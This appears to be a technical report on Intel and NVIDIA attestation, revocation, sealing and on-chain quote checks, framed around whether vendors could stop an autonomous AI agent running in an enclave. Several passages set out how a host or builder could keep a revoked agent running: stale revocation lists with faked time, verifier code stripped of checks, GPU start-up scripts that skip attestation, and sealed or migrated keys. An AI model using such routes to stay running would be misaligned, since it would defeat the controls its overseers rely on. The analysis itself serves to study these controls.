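A relying party can use the list to check providers against its own patching rules. For example, a company that gives its hosting providers 90 days to install a fix would accept a TDX file numbered 20 until 11 May 2026, 90 days after recovery 21 opened, and then require 21. A provider that offered the default edition after that date would fail the check even though Intel's signature on the file was valid.

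Providers that patch promptly can use the numbers too. When a server is patched for one recovery but not yet for the next, the "early" edition marks it out of date and the "standard" edition doesn't reflect the patch it has installed. Intel's service now accepts a specific number in the request, so the operator or the verifier can fetch the file for that recovery. Automata also stores the list on a blockchain, so smart contracts can follow either edition.

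None of this protects a verifier that doesn't check the number. Beekman urged anyone who buys verification as a service to ask whether the supplier had added the check. Fortanix has a commercial reason to stress the danger, because it sells such a service and said it had already added the check. But the gap itself is not in dispute, since Intel publishes the dates.

### Recovery 19, when Intel asked for too much

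Intel can also mark machines out of date by mistake. Recovery 19, which opened in May 2025, addressed a processor flaw called Indirect Target Selection. Operators of the older server processors affected, such as the third-generation Xeon Scalable line, should have been able to get a clean result by loading new microcode from the operating system and restarting their enclaves.

Intel's collateral also required a BIOS update. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Intel moderator Scott_R_Intel attributed this to "an implementation oversight" and said that the service had been "over-enforcing" the requirement. An operator who had followed Intel's instructions exactly therefore couldn't get the best attestation result from a verifier that used the new collateral.

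Intel planned the correction for 8 August 2025, twelve weeks after the recovery opened. It covered three processor families, and Intel promised to cover the rest soon. The new file did not fix the problem for everyone immediately, because hosting providers had to fetch new PCK certificates and anyone who ran a cache had to refresh it.

The error affected only verifiers that had requested the early edition or specifically number 19. Verifiers on the default edition were still using older collateral, and recovery 19 did not become their standard until 13 May 2026, nine months after the planned correction. The slow default protected its users from Intel's mistake, but it also left them unaware of unpatched machines for the same year. If an agent's key management service used the early edition and insisted on a clean result, it could have refused keys that summer to a machine that had the right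 microcode.

### What relying parties choose to accept

An OutOfDate verdict does not by itself cause a machine to be rejected. Intel tells relying parties that they may need to tolerate out-of-date machines for a time, and it builds that assumption into its own products.

Intel Trust Authority is a service that checks quotes on a customer's behalf. It applies each new recovery to its results as soon as Intel publishes it. Cloud providers need time to patch thousands of servers, so Intel warns customers that a status other than UpToDate is fairly common after a recovery. It advises them to accept such machines "within well-defined limits" to keep their businesses running, and it supplies sample policies with three kinds of limit:

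- a minimum date, so that the machine's patch level must be at least as recent as a day the customer names;
- a lifespan, so that a patch level remains acceptable for a set period, seven months in the example, even after a newer one replaces it;
- a list of security advisories that the customer is or is not willing to see outstanding.

The lifespan rule counts seven months from the date of the machine's existing patch level, so an outdated machine has a grace period of less than seven months. For example, a server fully patched for recovery 20 had a level dated 12 August 2025. It became out of date when recovery 21 opened on 10 February 2026, and the sample policy would have accepted it only until 12 March, a grace period of 30 days. If more than seven months had passed between the two recoveries, there would have been no grace period.

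During recoveries 18 and 20, Intel's quote verification library sometimes left out the advisories about the TDX module, though it still reported the correct status. A relying party that ignored the status and checked only for particular advisories could have accepted a server with a flaw it meant to exclude. Intel released a corrected library in late 2025.

A relying party that accepts only the status UpToDate will reject some machines that have every available fix. On certain processors, for example, Intel returns ConfigurationNeeded whenever hyper-threading, which lets one core run two tasks at once, is on. Intel's sample lifespan policy avoids this by treating four statuses as current.

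Microsoft is more cautious about adopting new collateral. Its verification service, Azure Attestation, compares SGX enclaves with a baseline that another Microsoft service assembles from Intel's data. That baseline may lag behind Intel's latest one. Microsoft's *Custom TCB baseline enforcement for SGX attestation (preview)* says the lag is meant to prevent attestation failures. The preview feature it describes lets customers enforce their own baseline. Customers who don't use it depend on Microsoft's baseline, and Microsoft also has to patch the Azure servers being checked.

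Microsoft recommends the service that supplies the baseline because it greatly reduces "attestation failures due to invalidation or revocation of Intel certificates". The failures may drop only because the service fetches replacement certificates in time. But a customer who wants Intel's revocations to take effect quickly would need to know how soon Microsoft passes them on.

Companies that run their own verification can create a grace period without any special service. Intel describes a method in which the company downloads fresh collateral the day before a recovery and keeps using it while it patches, which gives it up to 30 days before the files expire. If the company needs longer, it can set Intel's verification library to accept expired collateral, which leaves the grace period with no fixed end. The cache method gives every workload that depends on the cache the same grace period,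 whether or not its owner wants one.

Some hosts use Intel's early collateral, the stricter option. Phala, the company behind the framework that hosted TEE_HEE, offers a check that compares a customer's running virtual machines with this collateral and bypasses stored copies, according to Phala's *Run app TCB evaluation*. The customer sees the result, but whoever deals with the customer's agents must still decide whether an outdated result matters.

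### What a recovery does to an agent

A TCB recovery changes very little for an agent on a well-maintained server. The operator installs the fix, restarts the machine if the patch requires it, and the same hardware returns to a good status. An operator who is six months late also regains a good status on the day the work is finished, because Intel does not penalise machines for having been out of date. A processor that Intel no longer services cannot recover this way, because there is no fix to install.

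An agent on a neglected server is in a weaker position because it cannot patch its own host. If the operator stops maintaining the server but leaves it on, the agent keeps running while its attestation status worsens, first with relying parties that use the early edition and about a year later with those on the default. Strict relying parties will refuse its quotes, and a strict key management service may refuse to release the agent's keys after a restart.

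A recovery would be a poor way for Intel to stop a particular agent. It applies to every machine of the affected processor class, and Intel supplies the fix along with the downgrade, so an operator can keep the agent running just by installing the fix.

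## What can NVIDIA revoke or stop?

An agent that runs its own language model usually needs a graphics processing unit (GPU), and NVIDIA vouches for the GPU. Its verifiers normally check online with NVIDIA that a certificate is still valid, so they can detect a revocation at the next check instead of waiting for a stored list to expire. The agent's own virtual machine often runs this check before it loads the model.

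### Bringing a GPU inside the enclave

A TDX virtual machine does not protect data on a GPU, because the GPU is a separate device that cannot access the virtual machine's protected memory. For the two to work together, according to the software company Red Hat (2026), the GPU must support confidential computing, the operator must switch that mode on, the connection to the processor must be secure, and somebody must attest the GPU before using it. NVIDIA introduced the mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. The mode protects the model's weights and a conversation's working data while they are in the GPU's memory, as Forough and colleagues describe.

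The GPU's protection relies on the processor's enclave, which, according to Intel, establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data that passes between them. If that enclave is compromised, a GPU attestation proves much less. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that they could pass off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

An agent on a TDX server with its own NVIDIA GPU depends on both Intel and NVIDIA, and a strict relying party can refuse the agent if either company revokes the agent's attestation. NVIDIA's GPUs also work with AMD's equivalent of TDX, so an agent on an AMD server would depend on AMD and NVIDIA but not on Intel.

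### How a GPU proves that it is genuine

The verifier sends the GPU a random 32-byte number. The GPU returns a signed report containing that number and measurements of its current state. The verifier then runs three checks on the report.

The verifier first checks the GPU's identity. The GPU supplies a chain of certificates, and the check fails unless there are exactly five, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. The verifier follows the signatures up to NVIDIA's root certificate, using a copy that comes with the verification software. It also confirms that the firmware identifier in the report matches the one in the GPU's certificate.

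Next, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values. NVIDIA generates a signed file of expected measurements, called a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM), for each new version of the GPU's driver or firmware and hosts it on a central server. The verifier needs one RIM for the driver, which is the software the virtual machine uses to operate the GPU, and one for the firmware, called the VBIOS, which is stored on the GPU itself. If a measurement in the report differs from the expected value, the attestation fails.

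Finally, the verifier checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates involved. It uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets it request the status of a particular certificate and receive a signed response. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the response is "good", "revoked" or "unknown" and is valid for a limited time. NVIDIA says the service has covered both the certificates of individual H100 GPUs and the certificates that sign the RIMs since its first general release in July 2023.

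The verifier can include a new random number in each status request too, and the answer must then contain the same number. The host controls the virtual machine's network connection, so without this check a dishonest one could save a "good" answer and replay it after NVIDIA had revoked the certificate. The host can still block the request.

### The local verifier and NVIDIA's hosted service

A relying party can have NVIDIA check the GPU's evidence by sending it to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which fetches the RIMs, compares the measurements and returns a signed result (NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*). The service's error codes include one for failing to download a Nitro attestation document, which suggests that NVIDIA runs its verifier inside an Amazon enclave.

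The alternative is a local verifier, which makes the comparison on the customer's own machine. NVIDIA's command-line tool uses one by default. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the local verifier still contacts NVIDIA for the RIMs and the certificate status. Intel Trust Authority, the service that checks quotes for Intel's customers, can also use a local verifier for GPUs. Intel says this removes the call to NVIDIA's hosted service, but the RIMs and the certificate status still come from NVIDIA.

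NVIDIA's Trust Outpost product reduces this dependence by keeping copies of the RIMs and status answers on the customer's premises, including at sites with no internet connection. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it (NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*).

### What NVIDIA could withdraw

NVIDIA could revoke one GPU's certificate. The status service would then return "revoked" to every verifier that checked that GPU, and the operator could not fix the problem with an update. NVIDIA recommends that anyone who receives this result stop using the device or software and get a replacement. If NVIDIA revoked a certificate higher in the chain, every GPU beneath it would fail in the same way.

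NVIDIA could also revoke the certificate that signs the RIM for a particular driver or firmware version. An IETF wiki page shows that NVIDIA publishes RIMs per version rather than per GPU, so a revocation would affect every GPU using that version. The operator would have to switch to a version that NVIDIA had not revoked.

Replacing a revoked driver could be hard for an enclave agent. Under Intel's system, the host installs fixes underneath the agent's virtual machine, but the NVIDIA driver runs inside it. If the builders launched the agent so that nobody could change its software, and provided no way to update the driver, revoking that driver version could leave the agent unable to pass attestation on any GPU.

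The host is responsible for firmware but cannot always go back to an older version. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, some Hopper servers cannot return to firmware release 1.7.1 or earlier once 1.8.0 or later is installed. If NVIDIA revoked the newest release, operators who had already installed it might have to wait for the next one.

NVIDIA could remove a RIM from its server without revoking anything. The hosted service would then report that it could not find the file. The local verifier can use a copy saved on disk, so operators who had kept one could continue verifying. A saved copy does not help if NVIDIA has revoked the certificate that signed it, because the verifier still checks that certificate's status.

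Certificates can also expire. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends moving to a newer driver or firmware version if a RIM's certificate expires, and finding another GPU if the GPU's own certificate expires.

NVIDIA also controls access to the services. It said in advance that from 15 August 2025 all three would require an API key, a password that software sends with each request. Requests without a key would face rate limits that "significantly reduce service performance". NVIDIA offers free keys for research, and commercial licences for other uses. Under the terms for the free version, NVIDIA (2025) gives no service guarantee, forbids use in production, and collects the customer's IP address and the certificates that identify the GPU.

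NVIDIA could therefore cancel a customer's key, which would slow that customer's checks or perhaps block them. An ordinary software change can have a similar effect, even if NVIDIA revokes nothing. Ten days before the deadline, NVIDIA changed the format in which software sends the key to the status service. Older software did not work with the new format, and users of NVIDIA's tools needed version 2.6.2 or later. An agent with an older verifier that nobody could update would have been unable to use a key.

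Attestation has also failed on working hardware. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs have a repair feature that permanently switches off faulty memory channels so that the GPU can keep running. The repair changes the physical measurements used for attestation, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 did not recognise the new values as legitimate, so a GPU could fail attestation after a successful repair. NVIDIA stressed that these failures were not a security vulnerability, but a strict verifier would still have rejected the GPU.

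### What a verifier does with each answer

NVIDIA's verifiers stop in most cases when they do not get a "good" answer. The table lists the default behaviour and the options that NVIDIA documents.

| Answer | Default result | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The attestation continues | Nothing needed |
| Revoked | The attestation fails | Replace the GPU, or change the driver or firmware version |
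| On hold | The attestation fails | Switch on an option to continue despite the hold |
| Unknown | The verifier treats the certificate as invalid | No option to continue |
| No answer | The verifier retries, then stops with an error | Use stored answers that are still valid |
| RIM missing | The attestation fails | Supply a saved copy to the local verifier |

Putting a certificate "on hold" revokes it in a way the issuer can later undo, under the general standard for certificates. The status service returns "revoked" and lists a certificate hold as the reason. NVIDIA appears to use holds for driver and firmware versions, since its compatibility matrix directs readers to an explanation of the "CERTHOLD" status.

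The option to continue despite a hold is off by default in NVIDIA's command-line tool (NVIDIA's *Introduction*). If the operator turns it on, attestation can succeed, with a warning in the result (NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*). The developer library has the same setting (NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy*). NVIDIA can therefore discourage the use of a version by putting it on hold, while customers decide how long to tolerate it, much as Intel's customers can tolerate OutOfDate machines.

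The tools have no option to continue when the status service doesn't answer, so a local verifier on a server without internet access will fail unless it can get stored answers. Operators can point the verifier to a different address, such as a cache they run, but they can't forge a "good" answer because the verifier checks each answer's signature.

Storing OCSP answers reduces the effect of an outage but also delays revocation. The library can keep an answer for a period the operator sets or until the answer expires, whichever comes first (NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*). A stored answer can't contain a newly chosen random number, so a verifier that relies on stored answers generally has to give up the protection against replay. NVIDIA provides a setting that allows this.

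Relying parties can add their own conditions by giving the command-line tool a policy file, and attestation fails if the GPU does not meet them. The example in NVIDIA's *Command Reference* requires secure boot to be on and debugging to be off. The verifier's source code is public under a licence that allows changes, so a builder who wanted to ignore revocation could remove the check. Relying parties who read the agent's published code could see the change.

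### The check at start-up

When a GPU starts in confidential-computing mode, it does not accept work until somebody sets it to a state called Ready. According to NVIDIA, a successful attestation does not do this automatically, so the user or the software that manages the machine has to do it. NVIDIA's older verification tool can set the state based on the attestation result, but only if the user runs the tool with administrator rights (NVIDIA).

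The command that sets the GPU to Ready does not require proof that the GPU passed attestation. Google Cloud tells customers in its setup guide to run the command after each reboot. The GPU therefore requires someone to set it to Ready, but the software in the virtual machine determines whether NVIDIA must approve first.

Suppose two agents run the same model on identical servers. The first agent's start-up script attests the GPU and sets it to Ready only if the attestation passes. The second agent's script sets the GPU to Ready without checking anything. NVIDIA revokes the certificates of both GPUs, and a month later a power cut restarts both servers. The second agent loads its model and carries on, but the first cannot load its model because it cannot use its GPU.

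On an ordinary virtual machine, an administrator could log in and run the command by hand. An enclave agent may have no administrator who can do this. If the host edited the script, the measurement would change, and any key management service that checked it would refuse to release the agent's keys. The builders' choice of script can therefore bind everyone after launch, including the builders. In that case, NVIDIA's revocation blocks the model even if no outside party refuses to deal with the agent.

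A failed GPU check at start-up can stop an agent's model from running, but the agent's program can still run on the main processor and use any keys it holds. The agent cannot decide what to do next unless its builders gave it another model to fall back on, so for most agents this would amount to being unable to restart. Intel's certificate revocation has no such effect at start-up, because a TDX virtual machine can boot without checking whether Intel has revoked its host's certificate.

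The host can cause the same failure without NVIDIA. If it blocks the connection to the status service during start-up, the first agent's verifier will stop with an error.

A key management service can also check the GPU. In NVIDIA's documentation for protected containers, the virtual machine sends evidence from both the processor and the GPU to a service such as Trustee, an open-source project, to obtain the secret that decrypts the model. If the service withholds the secret because the GPU has been revoked, the model stays encrypted even if the second agent's permissive script sets the GPU to Ready. Whoever runs the key service can relax its policy, which isn't possible with a script fixed inside an enclave.

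### Whether anything checks a GPU in use

NVIDIA's attestation tools run when somebody calls them. A GPU's Ready state does not depend on repeated approval from NVIDIA, and Google's instructions require setting it again only after a reboot. If NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate while a model is running on it, the model keeps running unless the builders have arranged for another check.

A reply in *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, advises users concerned about security to change their scripts so that the virtual machine attests the GPU again from time to time. A builder who does this must also decide what happens when attestation fails. The script could stop the model, send an alert or only record the result.

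A relying party, such as a customer who sends sensitive data to an agent, can also repeat the check by requesting a new GPU report with a fresh random number before each session. After a revocation, the customer would refuse to send the data, but the agent could continue to serve others who did not check.

### Agents that use a model elsewhere

Many agents, like TEE_HEE, have no GPU in their enclave and call a model hosted elsewhere. NVIDIA could not have stopped TEE_HEE by revoking a GPU's attestation, because the agent never requested attestation evidence for the GPUs that ran the model. If one of those GPUs had failed attestation, the model provider could have replaced it or kept using it.

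If the agent's program requires the provider to use confidential GPUs, the agent acts as a relying party and would refuse a provider whose GPU NVIDIA had revoked. It could switch to another provider if its program allowed that. An agent that runs a model on its own GPU may not have this choice, since it would need either a replacement GPU from its host or a way to move itself to another server.

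## What happens to an agent that is already running?

A model that has already loaded keeps running after NVIDIA revokes its GPU's certificate. Intel's revocations don't stop running programs either, at least at first. Suppose that at noon on a Monday Intel adds the PCK certificate of an agent's server to its revocation list. The agent has been running for months, holds the private key to an Ethereum wallet and has open connections to several online services.

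### The first hours

When Intel revokes a server's attestation, it signs a new file and puts it on its certification service for verifiers to download. The processor never downloads this file, so immediately after the revocation the server is in the same state as before.

The steps that Intel's developer's manual lists for starting, entering and resuming an SGX enclave don't refer to a PCK certificate or a revocation list (Intel, 2026). The version check that TDX makes at start-up doesn't refer to them either. To start an SGX enclave, the processor verifies the program's signature, compares the program's measurement with the one the signer recorded, and checks that the enclave's settings are compatible with the signed ones. It then fixes the measurement and marks the enclave as ready. To enter a running enclave, the processor checks that the chosen thread is free, switches into enclave mode,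 saves some of the outside program's state and jumps to a set point in the enclave's code. If an interrupt forces it out, it saves its registers inside the enclave and can later resume where it stopped.

SGX does have one start-up control that involves Intel. A small program called the launch enclave must approve each new enclave, and after a reset the processor expects a launch enclave signed with Intel's key. If the firmware leaves this setting unlocked, the operator's software can select a different launch enclave. If the setting is locked, Intel could in principle write a stricter launch enclave, but the operator would have to install it, and it would affect only enclaves started afterwards.

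A builder could program the agent to check whether its hardware's attestation has been revoked and, if so, shut itself down, but the host could get around this fairly easily. An SGX enclave cannot make system calls or use input and output instructions, so it has to ask software outside the enclave to fetch Intel's revocation list. Outside software can also manipulate the processor's time counter, according to Intel's manual. To keep the agent running, the host could give it an old list and a false time that makes the list look current.

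Open connections survive the revocation as well. Two computers that set up an encrypted connection agree on keys and keep them in memory, and each side then checks only that incoming messages decrypt correctly. A company that verified the agent's attestation on Monday morning, before a revocation at noon, will still be exchanging messages with it that afternoon, unless the company's software asks for a new quote during the session.

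### One payment from a revoked machine

That afternoon the agent pays its hosting company 0.1 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) out of a balance of 2 ETH. The figures are invented, but the procedure is the same for any simple transfer. The agent's program fills in the Ethereum network's ID number, the company's address, the amount, the highest fee it will pay and a sequence number called the nonce. The wallet has already sent 41 transactions, numbered from 0, so the nonce is 41. The program hashes these fields, signs the hash with the wallet's private key and sends the signed transaction to a node, one of the computers that make up the Ethereum network.

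Each node that receives the transaction works out the sender's public key from the signature and hashes that key to get the sender's address. It looks up the address in its own copy of the ledger, then checks that 41 is the next nonce and that 2 ETH covers the payment plus the highest possible fee. A simple transfer uses 21,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work. At a price of 2 billionths of an ETH per unit, the fee is:

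21,000 × 0.000000002 = 0.000042 ETH

The wallet is left with 1.899958 ETH, and the hosting company has its money.

Nodes check a transaction using only its contents and the ledger. The transaction has no field for an attestation quote, and a node cannot check whether the signing key is stored in an enclave, on a laptop or on paper. Some smart contracts require an attestation before they act, but a plain transfer does not go through them.

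Revoking the certificate would not protect the money, even if Intel did it because an attacker had broken into the enclave and copied the wallet's key. The attacker could still sign transactions with that key, and the network would accept them just as it accepts the agent's.

### Accounts on websites and exchanges

A website checks a password against its own records. Once TEE_HEE had its access token, Twitter checked only that token. Tokens can expire, but a program can renew one by presenting another secret or logging in again. Cryptocurrency exchanges commonly give a customer's program a secret for signing orders, then check the signature on each order. A company may close an agent's account for its own reasons, but an entry on Intel's revocation list does not require it to.

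Nous Research mentions that an agent could also identify its posts by signing them with its private key, so that followers count only signed messages as its own. The signatures would still verify after a revocation, but followers would have less reason to believe that only the agent could produce them, because the evidence that the key had never left the enclave came from a quote. Followers who had checked the quote months earlier and never rechecked it would not notice the revocation.

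### The following weeks

The agent can still produce new quotes after the revocation, signed with the same attestation key. Verifiers reject them once they pick up the new list. The quickest do so by Tuesday morning and the slowest about 30 days later. They would normally also reject a quote saved from the previous month, since it comes with the same certificate.

The agent therefore loses its strict counterparties one at a time. A customer that demands a fresh quote with every job might stop sending work on Tuesday, while another continues until April. If those customers were the agent's only source of income, it would have to spend its savings. At 0.1 ETH a month, with the same fees, the wallet in the example would cover another 18 payments to the hosting company. The host would then switch off the unpaid server, so revocation could stop the agent about a year and a half later.

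An agent could move to a server whose certificate Intel has not revoked. Where the agent keeps its keys determines whether it can move, and whether it survives a reboot if it stays.

### Where the agent keeps its keys

The simplest design keeps the keys only in the enclave's memory, so no outside party has a copy to withhold. But a reboot or power cut erases the keys, and the money in the wallet can then never be recovered. This would happen even if the server's attestation had not been revoked.

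Sealing avoids this on SGX. The processor computes a sealing key whenever an enclave asks for one, roughly as follows:

sealing key = F(processor secrets, program identity, security versions)

Sealing works on a revoked machine as it did before the revocation, because the enclave can get its sealing key without using the PCK certificate or contacting Intel. The processor derives the key from secrets that come from keys Intel puts into the chip during manufacturing. It uses a one-way function, so nobody can work back from the sealing key to the secrets. The same enclave on the same processor can get the same key again after a reboot and use it to decrypt a file on the disk.

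The program identity can be either the enclave's exact measurement or the party that signed the program. If the agent seals by signer, its builders could sign a new program with the same product number and an equal or higher version number, and that program could read the agent's keys. An agent meant to be free of its builders' control should therefore seal by measurement. But any new version of its program then gets a different sealing key, so the old version has to transfer its secrets to the new one.

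The third option is a KMS, which releases the keys after checking a quote. If the program fetches its keys once and holds them in memory, a revocation has no effect until the program has to fetch them again. Some services instead keep the key and sign for the program, so an agent that depends on one must contact it for every payment.

The table assumes that Intel has revoked the certificate of the original server and that any new server is in good standing.

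| Where the keys are | While the agent runs | After a reboot on the same server | After a move to another server |
|---|---|---|---|
| In memory only | They work | Lost | Lost, unless the running agent sends them across first |
| Sealed to the processor | They work | The enclave unseals them | The new processor cannot unseal them, so the running agent has to send them across first |
| Released by a KMS | They work if the agent already has them | The KMS refuses if it checks revocation | The KMS releases them if the new server passes |

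Sealing helps an agent that stays on the revoked server, and a KMS helps one that moves to another. A builder can combine the two by having the agent seal a copy of whatever the KMS releases. The agent could then restart on the old server without contacting the KMS, which the KMS's owner may have wanted to prevent.

Secret Network, a blockchain whose nodes run code in SGX enclaves, describes its use of this technique in *Sealing*. Each enclave creates its signing key during remote attestation, then seals it. A node that restarts on the same machine can unseal its existing key.

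Agents in TDX virtual machines have a harder time. Cocoon's *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)*, part of the documentation for a network that runs AI models in TDX machines, says that TDX 1.5 has no native sealing and that version 2.0 is expected to add it. Intel already lists 2.0 versions of the TDX module for some Xeon 6 servers, but the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons still use 1.5.

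Cocoon and others fill the gap with a helper program in an SGX enclave on the same host. *Loose SEAL*, a design posted on Flashbots's forum, works in these steps:

1. The agent's virtual machine creates a pair of encryption keys and puts the public one in a quote.
2. The helper verifies the quote, then produces a quote of its own and compares the two to confirm that both come from the same machine.
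3. The helper derives a key from the virtual machine's measurements and its own SGX sealing key, and encrypts the result so that only the virtual machine can read it.
4. The helper sends the encrypted key with its own quote, which contains a hash of the encrypted key. The virtual machine verifies the quote and the hash before it decrypts anything.

This makes sealing depend on attestation again. Each program verifies a quote from the same server at every restart, so if either one checks Intel's revocation list, the agent can't get its key after a revocation, even though the helper could still compute it. A builder who wants the agent to survive a revocation would have to leave that check out of both programs. The design also needs a physical server on which the operator can run the helper next to the virtual machine, so it does not work on ordinary rented cloud machines.

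### Sealed data after a security update

Because the formula includes security versions, an update changes the sealing key. Suppose the agent seals its wallet key while the processor has microcode version 7, and the operator then installs version 8. The enclave's new sealing key can't open the sealed file. But the enclave can request the key for an earlier version, and the processor provides it as long as every component is at least as new as it was then. The enclave can therefore open the file with the version 7 key and seal the wallet key again under version 8.

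If the operator goes back to version 7, perhaps because the new BIOS causes trouble, the enclave cannot get the version 8 key, and the wallet key stays locked until the operator updates again. Intel has this rule because an attacker could otherwise reinstall the flawed microcode and use the flaw to read secrets that an enclave had sealed after the fix.

The processor compares each component's version separately, as a verifier does with TCB levels. Data sealed under microcode 8 and version 3 of a code module would not unseal on a machine with microcode 9 and version 2 of the module, because the module is older.

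Developers who use Intel's standard sealing functions do not have to recover the old key themselves after a BIOS update. Intel's support staff told a developer on the company's forum that the functions store what they need in the sealed file and can open it after a firmware update.

Intel recommends resetting the SGX settings on machines stuck out of date. On a server with several processors, the reset may lead the machine to create new root keys. If the sealing keys depend on the root keys, everything sealed before the reset would then be lost. An operator hosting an agent should check for this dependency before trying the reset.

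*Loose SEAL* handles updates differently. Its keys depend on the virtual machine's measurements, so a patch changes the keys only if it changes the measurements. According to the paper, if an update changes the status of the helper, the agent would have to rejoin a network of other machines and recover its state from them.

### Patches that force a restart

The host can load new microcode while enclaves are running, but according to Intel (2021), an SGX attestation reports the oldest microcode under which any enclave has run since the machine booted. An enclave that ran on flawed microcode may have leaked its secrets before the fix arrived, and *Support microcode updates affecting SGX*, a 2022 proposal on the Linux kernel mailing list, presumes that such enclaves are compromised. So an SGX agent on a newly patched server keeps attesting as out of date until somebody shuts it down and starts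 it again.

Operators once had to reboot the whole server to update the reported version. Intel then added an instruction, EUPDATESVN, that updates it without a reboot, but only when no enclave is using protected memory. So the operator closes every enclave on the machine, runs the instruction and launches the enclaves again.

An early version of Linux's support for the update destroyed all enclaves automatically after any microcode patch. Developers later rejected that as too intrusive because very few patches change the security version, according to a message published by the Linux news site LWN. Linux instead adopted Elena Reshetova's *x86/sgx*, which tries the update whenever a program opens SGX and no other program has it open. An agent that never exits can therefore hold back the reported version for every other enclave on the server. A hosting company with other SGX customers would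 have a reason to end the agent even if it had no objection to the agent itself.

Intel's recovery guidance lists what each kind of fix requires. A warm reset restarts the machine without cutting the power, unlike a cold reset.

| Fix | What the operator does | Effect on a running agent |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode for an SGX flaw, loaded by the operating system | Closes all enclaves and runs EUPDATESVN, or does a warm reset | An SGX agent restarts |
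| New TDX module, or microcode for a TDX flaw loaded by the operating system | Updates in place if the hypervisor supports it, otherwise does a warm reset | A TDX agent continues or restarts, depending on the hypervisor |
| Microcode that only the BIOS can load | Installs a new BIOS and restarts the server | The agent restarts |
| New authenticated code module (signed firmware that runs at start-up) | Installs a new BIOS and does a cold reset | The agent restarts |
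| New version of one of Intel's own enclaves, such as the Quoting Enclave | Reloads that enclave | The agent continues |

Of the five recoveries numbered 17 to 21, three required a BIOS update on fourth-generation Xeon Scalable servers, one required only a new TDX module, and one did not affect those servers. An operator who applied each fix on time would have restarted the server at least three times in about two years. Some hosts may be able to move a running virtual machine to another server first, so an agent inside it could avoid the interruption.

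An agent that keeps its keys only in memory would lose them at the first of these restarts, even if Intel had never revoked anything. Its operator must either leave the server unpatched, so that more and more relying parties refuse its quotes, or install the fix and lose the wallet.

For an agent that depends on a KMS, an earlier revocation takes effect when the agent restarts. The agent may have run for five months on a revoked server with its keys in memory. But when the operator installs the BIOS update and relaunches it, the agent must send the KMS a new quote, and a KMS that checks revocation will refuse to release the keys. The update does not get around the revocation, because Intel can also refuse to certify the machine at its new patch level. If the agent has its own GPU and its start-up script requires attestation, it must also pass NVIDIA's check during the restart.

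The operator, not Intel, sets the date of that restart by deciding when to patch, unless the power fails first. An operator who wants to keep a revoked agent running can put off every fix that needs a reboot, but the server's other work must then also run on a machine with published flaws. Meanwhile, the agent can move its keys to another server if its builders gave it a way to do so.

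## Do smart contracts and TEE networks check revocation?

An ordinary Ethereum transfer goes through whether or not Intel has revoked the sender's machine. But a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can require an Intel quote before it pays an agent or accepts its work, and some blockchain networks require one from each computer that joins. Whether a revocation then has any effect depends on what data the contract checks the quote against and whether it checks the agent again.

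### How a contract verifies a quote

A contract can read only the data on its own blockchain, so it cannot query Intel's servers to check whether a certificate is still valid. Someone has to copy Intel's signed collateral onto the chain first. Automata's *Onchain PCCS* describes contracts that store this collateral so that each application does not have to run its own cache.

Applications that use the store do not have to trust whoever posted a file, because the storage contracts verify Intel's signature on it. According to Automata's documentation, the contract also rejects the signed list of TCB evaluation data numbers if the list or Intel's signing certificate has expired, if Intel has revoked that certificate, or if the list is older than the stored copy. This last check stops anyone from restoring an outdated list that has a genuine Intel signature.

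With the collateral in place, verification takes four steps:

1. The agent, or anyone acting for it, sends the quote to an entry contract.
2. The entry contract reads the quote's version number and forwards the quote to a verifier contract written for that version.
3. The verifier contract reads the collateral from the store, follows the signatures to Intel's root certificate, checks the revocation lists and works out the machine's TCB status.
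4. The entry contract returns the result. For a quote that passes, this includes the TCB status, the processor class, any outstanding advisories and the body of the quote, which contains the measurements. For a quote that fails, it is an error message.

The developers of the contract that requested the check have to write the remaining rules themselves. They must compare the measurements with those of the program they expect, because a genuine Intel machine can produce a valid quote for any program. They must also choose which statuses to accept, which Automata's *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* leaves to each verifier's policy. Automata's published sample contract tests only whether verification succeeded. A developer who copied it unchanged would accept every status that the verifier counts as a success, and the function's reference page doesn't list those statuses.

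Developers also choose the edition of Intel's data. Automata's verifier uses the standard edition by default, so a downgrade can take a year to reach it. The caller can instead name a specific evaluation data number. The contract should fix that number itself, because if the agent's transaction supplied it, the host of an unpatched server could pick an old one. The choice of edition does not delay revocation lists.

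### What a check costs

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, puts the cost of one full check at about 4 to 5 million gas. At the price used earlier for the agent's payment to its host, 4.5 million gas costs:

4,500,000 × 0.000000002 = 0.009 ETH

That is about 214 times the fee for a simple transfer. If the agent had to pay for one check a day, it would spend 0.27 ETH a month, nearly three times its hypothetical hosting bill of 0.1 ETH.

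A zero-knowledge proof makes this cheaper. Someone runs the verification program on an ordinary computer and produces a short proof that it ran correctly, and the contract checks only the proof. Automata says this method uses about 300,000 gas and that the proof takes two to five minutes to produce. Daily checks would cost 0.018 ETH a month in gas, plus the cost of producing the proofs.

The cheaper method adds another party that can interrupt attestation. If a version of the proof system has a security flaw, its on-chain verifier can freeze that version, and Automata warns that proofs made with that version may then fail. An agent that could produce only that kind of proof would have to use the expensive check or wait for an update, even though Intel had done nothing.

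### Flaws that could have hidden a revocation

Reviewers have found errors in these contracts that would have let a revoked machine pass. Trail of Bits' *Automata* (2025), a security review, lists 13 issues, and the three rated high severity all concern expired or revoked certificates. In the first, the verifier accepted revocation lists that had expired or didn't apply to the certificate in question, so a machine would have passed if the list was older than its revocation. The second let someone bypass the check against the root authority's list, which Intel would use to revoke an intermediate authority. The third let the zero-knowledge method accept expired certificates. The published summary doesn't cover whether Automata fixed these flaws.

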